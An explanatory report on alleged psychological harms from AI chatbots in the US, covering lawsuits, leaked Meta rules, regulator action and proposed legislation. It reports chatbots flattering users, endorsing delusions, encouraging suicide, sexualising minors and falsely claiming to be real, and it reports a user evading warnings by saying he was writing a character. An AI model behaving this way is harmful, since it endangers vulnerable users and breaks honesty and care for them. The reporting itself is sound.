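# Psychological and social harms attributed to AI chatbots, and the safeguards demanded after criticism from both US parties

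## What chatbots do and the kinds of harm attributed to them

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in ordinary language. The chatbots in dispute, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the characters on Character.AI, run on large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text. Since 2024, families, clinicians and officials in the United States have blamed such chatbots for suicides, delusions, emotional dependence, sexual exchanges with minors, withdrawal from other people and violence. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have jointly criticised the companies and proposed measures ranging from parental controls to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

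### How a chatbot produces a reply

A large language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is given the conversation so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. No employee writes or checks the reply. The choice of each piece usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

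Training gives the model this ability in two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The model predicts how a text continues, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to improve its predictions. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any kind of writing. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a usable assistant. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training rewards the kind they prefer.

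People often like agreement and praise, so their approval is an imperfect measure of good advice. Training chatbots on human approval can therefore favour replies that validate the user, as Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. A model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

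Training also shapes how the model talks to users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the "Assistant". On this account, a user talks to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Some of the character's warmth is deliberate. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, writes in *The persona selection model* that it trains Claude to converse naturally and respond warmly.

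A company can also give a model a different character through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A trait that barely shows in the default assistant may show strongly when the prompt specifies it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) starts from this possibility. A companion app can use a system prompt to make a model that helps with spreadsheets elsewhere play a devoted girlfriend or a brooding vampire.

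Chatbots' memory and voice features come from the software around the model. The model does not ordinarily carry anything over from one chat to the next, so the app stores notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the model's input before it answers. A reply on Thursday can then mention the user's quarrel with a sister on Monday. With voice, the user speaks and the chatbot answers aloud, in a tone and at a pace the company has chosen, so the exchange resembles a phone call.

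A chatbot product differs from the model it runs on. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Other companies can build on a model through an API, an interface that lets their own apps call the model directly. A safeguard that OpenAI puts into the ChatGPT app does not automatically protect someone who uses the same model through another company's app.

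### Assistants, companions and therapy bots

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude are meant for any task, from homework to tax questions. Companion chatbots serve as a friend, partner or character. Bengio and colleagues describe them as chatbots for emotional engagement that often take on intimate social roles, and report that some have tens of millions of active users. They cite a survey of 404 regular users in which enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing, ahead of stress relief and wanting company.

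Purpose-built therapy bots are a smaller class, designed for a clinical aim such as managing the symptoms of depression. Their makers usually keep them under much tighter control than consumer products, with clinicians overseeing the design. Both the bots and the tests for judging them are still at an early stage. A general assistant is not a therapy bot, even when someone consults it about panic attacks.

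However, a general assistant can become a companion, since people sometimes form attachments to it without meaning to while using it for ordinary work. Statutes and bills differ in how they define "companion". Defining the term by the maker's purpose excludes these users, while defining it by what the software can do may cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

### How many people use them

The most often quoted figures on teenagers' chatbot use come from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*, and 64% said they used chatbots. According to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*, 28% of respondents used one daily, and more than half of those daily users did so at least several times a day.

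Newer figures are higher and cover younger children. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census. It published the results that October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Among teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used one.

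Estimates of emotional use vary much more widely. In Pew's 2025 survey, 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of the 19.2%, 63.3% had told nobody. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the highest estimate, from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. In that survey, 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for companionship or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety.

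Differences in question wording probably explain much of this spread. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be all right. His use would count under a question about stress but might not under one about emotional support.

The most recent national figures for adults come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one every day. One in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support and 4% for companionship. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 3% for Character.AI. Daily use is most common among adults under 50. The Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 31% of those aged 18 to 29 and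 34% of those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots daily, compared with 7% of those over 64.

### Six kinds of alleged harm

Complaints against chatbots fall into six categories, and a single case may involve several. An event can fit a category even if a chatbot did not cause it.

The most serious complaint is about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. For example, a user writes that she sees no reason to live past the weekend, and the chatbot ignores the remark or tells her that her reasoning is sound. Ignoring it is a failure of crisis response, which is what a chatbot or company does when a user shows signs of suicide risk, such as giving a hotline number or alerting a person. Encouraging suicide is worse, whether by endorsing the wish to die, helping with a plan or discouraging the user from confiding in anyone. A suicide by someone who used a chatbot does not in itself count as either, and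 neither does a conversation about suicide for a school essay or after a bereavement. Even specialists disagree about what an adequate reply looks like. Clinicians who rated replies to distressed users for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Another complaint is that chatbots reinforce delusions. A man suspects that his neighbours have wired his flat, and evening after evening the replies treat each new noise as further proof. A delusion is a fixed false belief, which the person goes on holding in the face of plain evidence against it. It counts as AI-associated if it arises or worsens alongside chatbot use. Nagata and colleagues pass on a sorting of the documented cases by the part the chatbot may have played:

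- a catalyst, where symptoms first appear after intense use;
- an amplifier of early symptoms that were already there;
- a "co-author" that helps to build up a harmful story over many exchanges;
- the object of the belief, as when the user thinks the chatbot is sentient or is persecuting him.

Many strange convictions are not delusions. Someone may believe in astrology or a homemade theory of physics and still be open to doubt, and someone who repeats a chatbot's factual error may only need correcting. "Spiritual awakenings" are harder to classify. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users report them and that they can be destabilising, though they are not recognised as mental illness. The press often calls all of this "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is also broader than delusion and can include hallucinations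 and disorganised thinking.

Chatbots are accused of having sexual or romantic exchanges with minors, such as when a character playing a boyfriend leads a 13-year-old into a sexual scene. Whether an exchange counts depends on the user's age and the content of the replies, not on whether the child started it or was visibly distressed afterward. "Romantic" is much broader than "sexual" because it includes declarations of love with no sexual content, so a rule against romance will affect many more conversations than a rule against sex. The complaint doesn't cover a factual answer to a teenager's question about contraception or help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. It also doesn't cover the same role-play with an adult, so a company needs some idea of the user's age to tell whether an instance has occurred. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists tests for sexual content and minors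 separately from those for emotional reliance, though a romantic character could raise both problems with the same child.

Emotional dependence is a strong need for the chatbot that persists despite distress or damage to the rest of the user's life. A student might, for example, twice delete a companion app because it keeps him up at night, and reinstall it within a day each time. Someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot on translation work and closes it without a thought is a heavy user but not a dependent one. Nagata and colleagues look for loss of control, distress, impaired daily life and continued use despite bad consequences, which are signs adopted from research on gaming and other digital habits. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and fondness for a chatbot would not meet either standard.

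Complaints about dependence often also describe social displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people. For example, a girl who used to eat lunch with friends now spends the hour in the library talking to a character. Identifying displacement requires comparing how a person spent their time before and after they began using the chatbot, because someone who was already alone and gave up television for it has not lost any time with people. Displacement is also different from loneliness, a feeling people can have even in a crowded house. Displacement can occur without any craving, because a chatbot is easier to reach than a friend.

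The sixth complaint is that chatbots encourage violence against others. For example, a user writes that his mother is poisoning him, and the chatbot accepts the accusation and calls his anger justified. This example combines delusion with encouragement, but a user with a real grievance and no delusion could get similar replies. The complaint covers only replies that endorse, urge or help to plan harm to a person, so it excludes writing a violent thriller with a chatbot or venting about an employer. A related problem, usually called misuse, arises when a user has already decided on an attack and wants technical help. The complaint is then that the chatbot assisted the plan, not that it helped to form it.

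### Harm from one reply and harm over months

Some of these harms can happen in a single message, such as a reply that endorses a suicide plan or describes a sexual act to a child. Anyone who reads such a reply can see what went wrong, and a company can test for it by sending the model a dangerous prompt and grading the answer. Dependence and displacement cannot happen in a single message because they are changes in how someone lives. Delusions and violence may involve one plainly reckless reply or hundreds of mild ones.

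Morrin and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists and researchers at King's College London, argue that much of the risk builds up over long conversations. Users may sleep badly, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot, even though no single reply looks unsafe. The researchers object that most safety tests grade one reply or a script of about five turns, although harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which produced disturbing messages for the journalist Kevin Roose in 2023. The worst came late in the session, and Microsoft then temporarily capped the length of conversations.

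Risk can also be spread over separate chats. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that one conversation may contain faint signs of harmful intent, and a later one may contain a request that looks innocent on its own. For such cases, the company now has a model write short "safety summaries", which it keeps for a limited time and separately from ChatGPT's ordinary memory.

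Even a complete record of the chats would leave much unknown about the user. People in very different states of mind can type nearly the same words, and psychiatrists' highest-risk patients sometimes say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to follow users as well as their chats, by asking how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against their beliefs, and how they slept that night.

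## The deaths, lawsuits and leaked rules that drew criticism from both parties

Most of what the public knows about these harms comes from lawsuits. After a death or a breakdown, families have searched a relative's phone, found months of chats and quoted the worst of them in complaints. The companies have responded by citing other parts of the same chats and facts about the person's earlier life. Courts have tested very little of this material, so most of it remains allegation.

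### The first suits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court. She alleged that her son had become intensely attached to a chatbot playing the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen and had grown isolated. She also alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into sexual conversations. According to her complaint, he expressed suicidal thoughts in his final conversations, and the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible". In an earlier exchange, which the New York Times published, the chatbot had objected when he mentioned killing himself.

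Garcia accused Character.AI of marketing a dangerous and untested product without adequate safeguards. The company said it was heartbroken by the death, and it added pop-up messages directing users to mental health resources. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. Google said it had played no part in building the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead and said she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

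More families sued. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, lists their accusations, including that chatbots gave children sexual content and encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. One suit concerned a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Her family alleges that she told one character about her suicidal thoughts. They also allege that other characters, some modelled on figures from children's fiction, had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

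Democrats were the first in Congress to take notice. In April 2025 Senators Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, with no Republican co-signers, wrote to Character.AI and to the makers of Chai and Replika, two other companion apps, asking how the companies trained their chatbots and protected young users.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

Republicans joined the criticism that August. On the 14th, Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to write. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. One passage expressly permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although another prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

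The document was a standard for judging replies, and Reuters noted that Meta did not present everything in it as an ideal or even preferable answer. It is good evidence of what the company was prepared to tolerate, but much weaker evidence of how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way. Measuring that would require a sample of the conversations.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which he said barred content that sexualises children. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

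Reuters published a second story the same day about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had begun having episodes of confusion. He had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Billie", fell while hurrying for a train and died of his injuries three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. A safeguard that applies only to children would not have covered him.

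Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of Meta the day after the reports. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, supported him. Two Democrats, Welch and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, condemned the rules. Another Democrat, Ron Wyden of Oregon, argued that Section 230, the law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect a company's own chatbot. Later that month, 44 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold them accountable for harm to children.

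The investigation was Hawley's, but senators of both parties agreed on the substance almost immediately. Agreement was easy because the document was in Meta's own words and people could object to it without deciding what had caused a death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The dispute spread to OpenAI on 26 August 2025, twelve days after the Reuters reports, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in southern California, had died by suicide in April, and they had found his conversations with ChatGPT when they searched his phone.

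According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was telling it about his suicidal thoughts. Its early replies encouraged him to think positively. From January 2025, his parents allege, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, presented itself as the one who truly understood him and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody at the company acted. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they accused OpenAI of removing safeguards from GPT-4o, the model he used, to keep people engaged.

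On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about users in crisis and conceded that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly offer a hotline number at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its training.

In its November court filing, OpenAI called the death devastating and denied that it was responsible. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. It said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had obtained information about suicide from another AI service and a website. OpenAI also said he had got around warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was creating a character, and had told ChatGPT that people he trusted had ignored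 his appeals for help. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A chatbot can refer someone to a hotline 100 times over seven months and still produce the replies the Raines quote. The number of referrals shows that ChatGPT often detected the danger, which helps OpenAI's defence but also supports the parents' complaint that it carried on anyway. Adam's earlier history of suicidal thoughts bears on whether the chats caused his death, but it does little to defend the replies, because crisis responses exist for people with such a history.

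### The trade commission and the Senate hearing

Within three weeks, on 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children, enforced their age limits, approved characters, used personal data and made money from engagement.

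The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The commission can use the answers in a public report or a later enforcement case. It does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, but all three were Republicans, because President Trump had removed the Democratic members that spring.

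Hawley chaired the hearing on 16 September as head of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, whose senior Democrat was Dick Durbin of Illinois. Members of both parties questioned the witnesses sympathetically. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, compared the chatbots to cars without proper brakes and told the parents that the product was at fault.

Three parents testified. Matthew Raine said his son had first used ChatGPT for homework help and had come to confide in it. He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Garcia asked for age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, described her autistic son's self-harm after months on Character.AI. She said the company had tried to move her lawsuit into private arbitration under terms he had accepted as a child. She wanted independent certification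 of AI products before release and a guarantee that families could sue in open court.

Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted chatbots to remind users regularly that they were not human, and to be banned from posing as psychologists. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted companies to bar minors from companion chatbots. The witnesses agreed about the danger, but their proposals ranged from on-screen reminders to excluding minors, and the later bills differ in similar ways.

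No company executive testified. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages, that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in fiction, and that it would try to reach the parents of a teenager in crisis. Character.AI went further that autumn and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still use its tools for making stories and videos. Hawley and Blumenthal had just introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots.

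### Seven suits in one day and the killing of Suzanne Adams

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Earlier public cases had mostly concerned children, but six of the seven plaintiffs or victims in these suits were adults, and three were alive.

Four of the suits concerned suicides:

- Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree. His family quotes replies, sent in the hours before he died, that praised him for being ready.
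- Amaurie Lacey, 17, allegedly received information about methods from ChatGPT.
- Joshua Enneking, 26, had asked when ChatGPT would report a user to the authorities. According to his family, it answered that only imminent and specific plans would qualify. He then described such plans, and nobody raised an alarm.
- Joe Ceccanti, 48, went to hospital with a psychotic episode that his widow attributes to ChatGPT. He later went back to the chatbot, stopped therapy and died.

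The three surviving plaintiffs described delusions. Allan Brooks, from Ontario, came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that endangered the world's encryption. Jacob Irwin, from Wisconsin, needed hospital treatment for mania after ChatGPT endorsed his theory about bending time. Hannah Madden, from North Carolina, alleged that replies presented as spiritual guidance had led her to leave her job and fall into debt. The plaintiffs in all seven suits blamed GPT-4o and accused OpenAI of releasing it too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases incredibly heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

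In another case, on 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at her home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. ChatGPT had agreed that his fears were justified, told him his risk of delusion was close to zero and said a restaurant receipt contained hidden references to his mother and a demon.

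Soelberg had posted many of these exchanges on Instagram and YouTube, so they were public before any lawsuit. They are among the clearest examples of a chatbot endorsing a delusion, but they don't show how he would have behaved without it. Police reports of his drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts date back to 2018, years before ChatGPT existed.

In December 2025 the bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had built the suspicions of her killer, Soelberg, into a universe that took over his life. Soelberg's estate sued the company separately in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. OpenAI again called the events heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

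OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons*, arguing that the family was already suing over the same deaths in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled on the overlap between the two suits and did not decide whether ChatGPT provoked the killing.

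### The letter from 42 attorneys general

The adult cases changed what officials asked for. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote about what they called "sycophantic and delusional outputs" to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and Character.AI. The Republican attorneys general of Pennsylvania and West Virginia led the effort with their Democratic counterparts in New Jersey and Massachusetts.

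The August letter had concentrated on children, but this one also covered vulnerable adults, and its demands resembled the rules for unsafe products and data breaches. The attorneys general wanted independent auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval, public procedures for reporting harmful replies, and direct notice to users who had received such replies. They also wanted safety decisions to rest with people who weren't responsible for revenue. They asked the companies to commit to these measures by 16 January 2026.

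The letter was not legally binding, but the attorneys general who wrote it could enforce their states' consumer protection laws without waiting for Congress, and some later went to court.

### Shootings, and the question of telling the police

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, most of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, and some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence. The company's leaders decided against it because they judged that the account did not show a credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm.

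Families affected by the shooting sued OpenAI over that decision. The company's staff had noticed the danger and closed the account, and the families argue that the staff should also have told the police. Most of the other complaints depend instead on a bad reply from the chatbot. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, found the meeting disappointing and threatened legislation. OpenAI then said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed its guidelines on when to notify the police.

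A warning rule also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook after the Canadian case. Companies see many violent fantasies, thriller drafts and angry outbursts, and must decide which to report without knowing which will precede an attack. A low threshold would send the police to many harmless users and might discourage people who need help from writing about what troubles them.

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two men killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. The accused gunman had consulted ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and she alleges that the chatbot assisted the attack. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

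Google faces a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, 36, who died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife, and that the conversations had earlier led him to attempt an attack near Miami's airport. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. OpenAI gave essentially the same answer in the Raine case, and both answers raise the question of what else the chatbots wrote between referrals.

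### The cases against OpenAI in 2026

By the start of 2026, so many families had sued OpenAI in California that the courts began handling the cases together. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 suits coordinated at the end of January, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers all seven of the November suits. The case number is JCCP 5431, which stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's procedure for grouping such cases.

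A single judge in San Francisco supervises the exchange of evidence in the coordinated suits and decides the legal questions they share, but each family keeps its own claim. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, the court found common questions of law and fact in suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego. A ruling on one of those questions could now decide many cases against OpenAI at once.

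The group of lawsuits against OpenAI has grown quickly. At the beginning of December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 of them, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. None appears to have reached trial.

The most important question the lawsuits share is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability generally does not apply to services, so a family would have to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that features such as emotional intimacy are design choices, and that a bad design is a defect.

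The National Law Review contrasts two California decisions from 2023 on whether social media should be treated as a product. In one, a state judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, was more like a service than a product. In the other, a federal judge considered whether each disputed feature resembled a product, rather than classifying whole platforms. The second approach looks easier to apply to a chatbot, since a court could treat memory or an age check as a product feature without deciding what ChatGPT is as a whole. Conway took a similar approach in the Garcia case when she allowed product claims about the design of Character.AI's app, though her ruling does not bind California courts.

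One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel Habib, told the broadcaster KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The family alleges that after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophical mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. They say that when he asked in late March whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. These exchanges took place about six months after OpenAI announced its new protections for teenagers, so the company cannot easily attribute the case to the period before them.

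States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the states coordinated but filed separately. All the attorneys general except Arizona's were Republicans, so the lawsuits are much less evenly divided between the parties than the letters were.

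The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They argue that it promised parents and the public a safe product while knowing of its dangers, including suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of these claims resemble those in the states' recently settled cases against Meta over social media. To win damages for a death, parents must connect the chatbot to it, which is the hardest part of their case. A state alleging deception can instead try to show that the company's public statements about safety were untrue.

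### Character.AI's settlements and bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's suit over the first death, and Google also settled with the families. The suits ended without a jury trial or a finding on whether the app had caused any harm, so Conway's preliminary ruling remains the main legal result of the Garcia case.

Nine months later, on 12 October 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. A filing also ordinarily pauses private lawsuits against the company, and the people suing must then claim a share of its assets alongside other creditors.

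Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its bankruptcy filing on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits clearly contributed, but it is hard to say how much. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, had barred minors from its main feature and was competing with far larger firms. Its previous chief executive had left for Disney the month before.

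The sale became a dispute about privacy. On the eve of the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The records included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Some children had written about self-harm and eating disorders to characters that posed as therapists or doctors. In mid-November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its initial bidder, at $10 million in cash. The firm was one day old and had a financial backer whose name Character.AI asked the court to keep secret. The proposed contract put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the data.

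On 24 November a coalition of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, announced its opposition. The December 2025 letter also came from 42 attorneys general, but the two groups differ in membership. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names the states, which range from California and New York to Florida and Oklahoma. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that bankruptcy did not release it from that promise. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

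In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its app, brand and models with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is in cash and that the backer is an investment fund called Octave Fund I. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, but will not get the app or the chats. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

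Character.AI now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. That concedes much of what the states had asked for, but possibly not all, because the coalition also objected to the transfer of chats that users wrote while they were minors. Someone who confided in a character at 15 and is now 19 has an adult account, and the company's announcement does not make clear whether those old conversations will be transferred with it.

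Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both sales by about the end of the month. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is ready to take the app if Smirks and Pangs withdraws. If no sale goes through, Character.AI has said it will wind down the platform.

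## The case for barring minors from companion chatbots and making companies liable

Character.AI's bankruptcy does not change the rest of the market. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for new legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot makers to test whether their products are safe for children. Bereaved parents, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal and consumer groups all want Congress to change that. They agree that the companies have had long enough to police themselves, but disagree about which laws to pass.

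Hawley and Blumenthal would bar minors from companion chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The Consumer Federation of America would let minors keep using chatbots, but only with the risky features switched off, and make companies pay for the injuries their chatbots cause.

The parents also differ on who should be protected. At the September 2025 Senate hearing, which Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) reproduces, Megan Garcia said nobody under 18 should have access to chatbots in their current form. Matthew Raine wanted adults protected as well, because he did not want a 20-year-old to hear from a chatbot what his son had heard.

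Many supporters back more than one of these proposals. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, co-sponsored the version of Hawley's ban that a Utah Republican introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Ten weeks later she introduced her own liability bill.

### Why supporters want Congress to act

Hawley told the hearing that companies expose children to these dangers solely for profit, and that profit depends on engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". Those documents are good evidence that Meta wanted people to come back, as most app makers do, but weaker evidence that it wanted them to become dependent. Character.AI's users reportedly spent more than two hours a day on the app, yet the company was losing millions of dollars a month.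 Garcia told the senators that investors saw children's emotional dependence as a route to market dominance, a goal that a company might pursue for years at a loss.

Supporters also argue that children are poor judges of simulated empathy. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said at the hearing that puberty makes adolescents unusually sensitive to approval, while the parts of the brain that restrain impulses are still developing. A chatbot that agrees with almost everything offers endless approval and gives teenagers no practice in the small quarrels and misunderstandings that teach compromise. Prinstein cited research that links the quality of adolescent friendships to health, earnings and mortality 40 years later. That research concerns friendships between people, and he acknowledged that studies of AI's long-term effects were badly needed.

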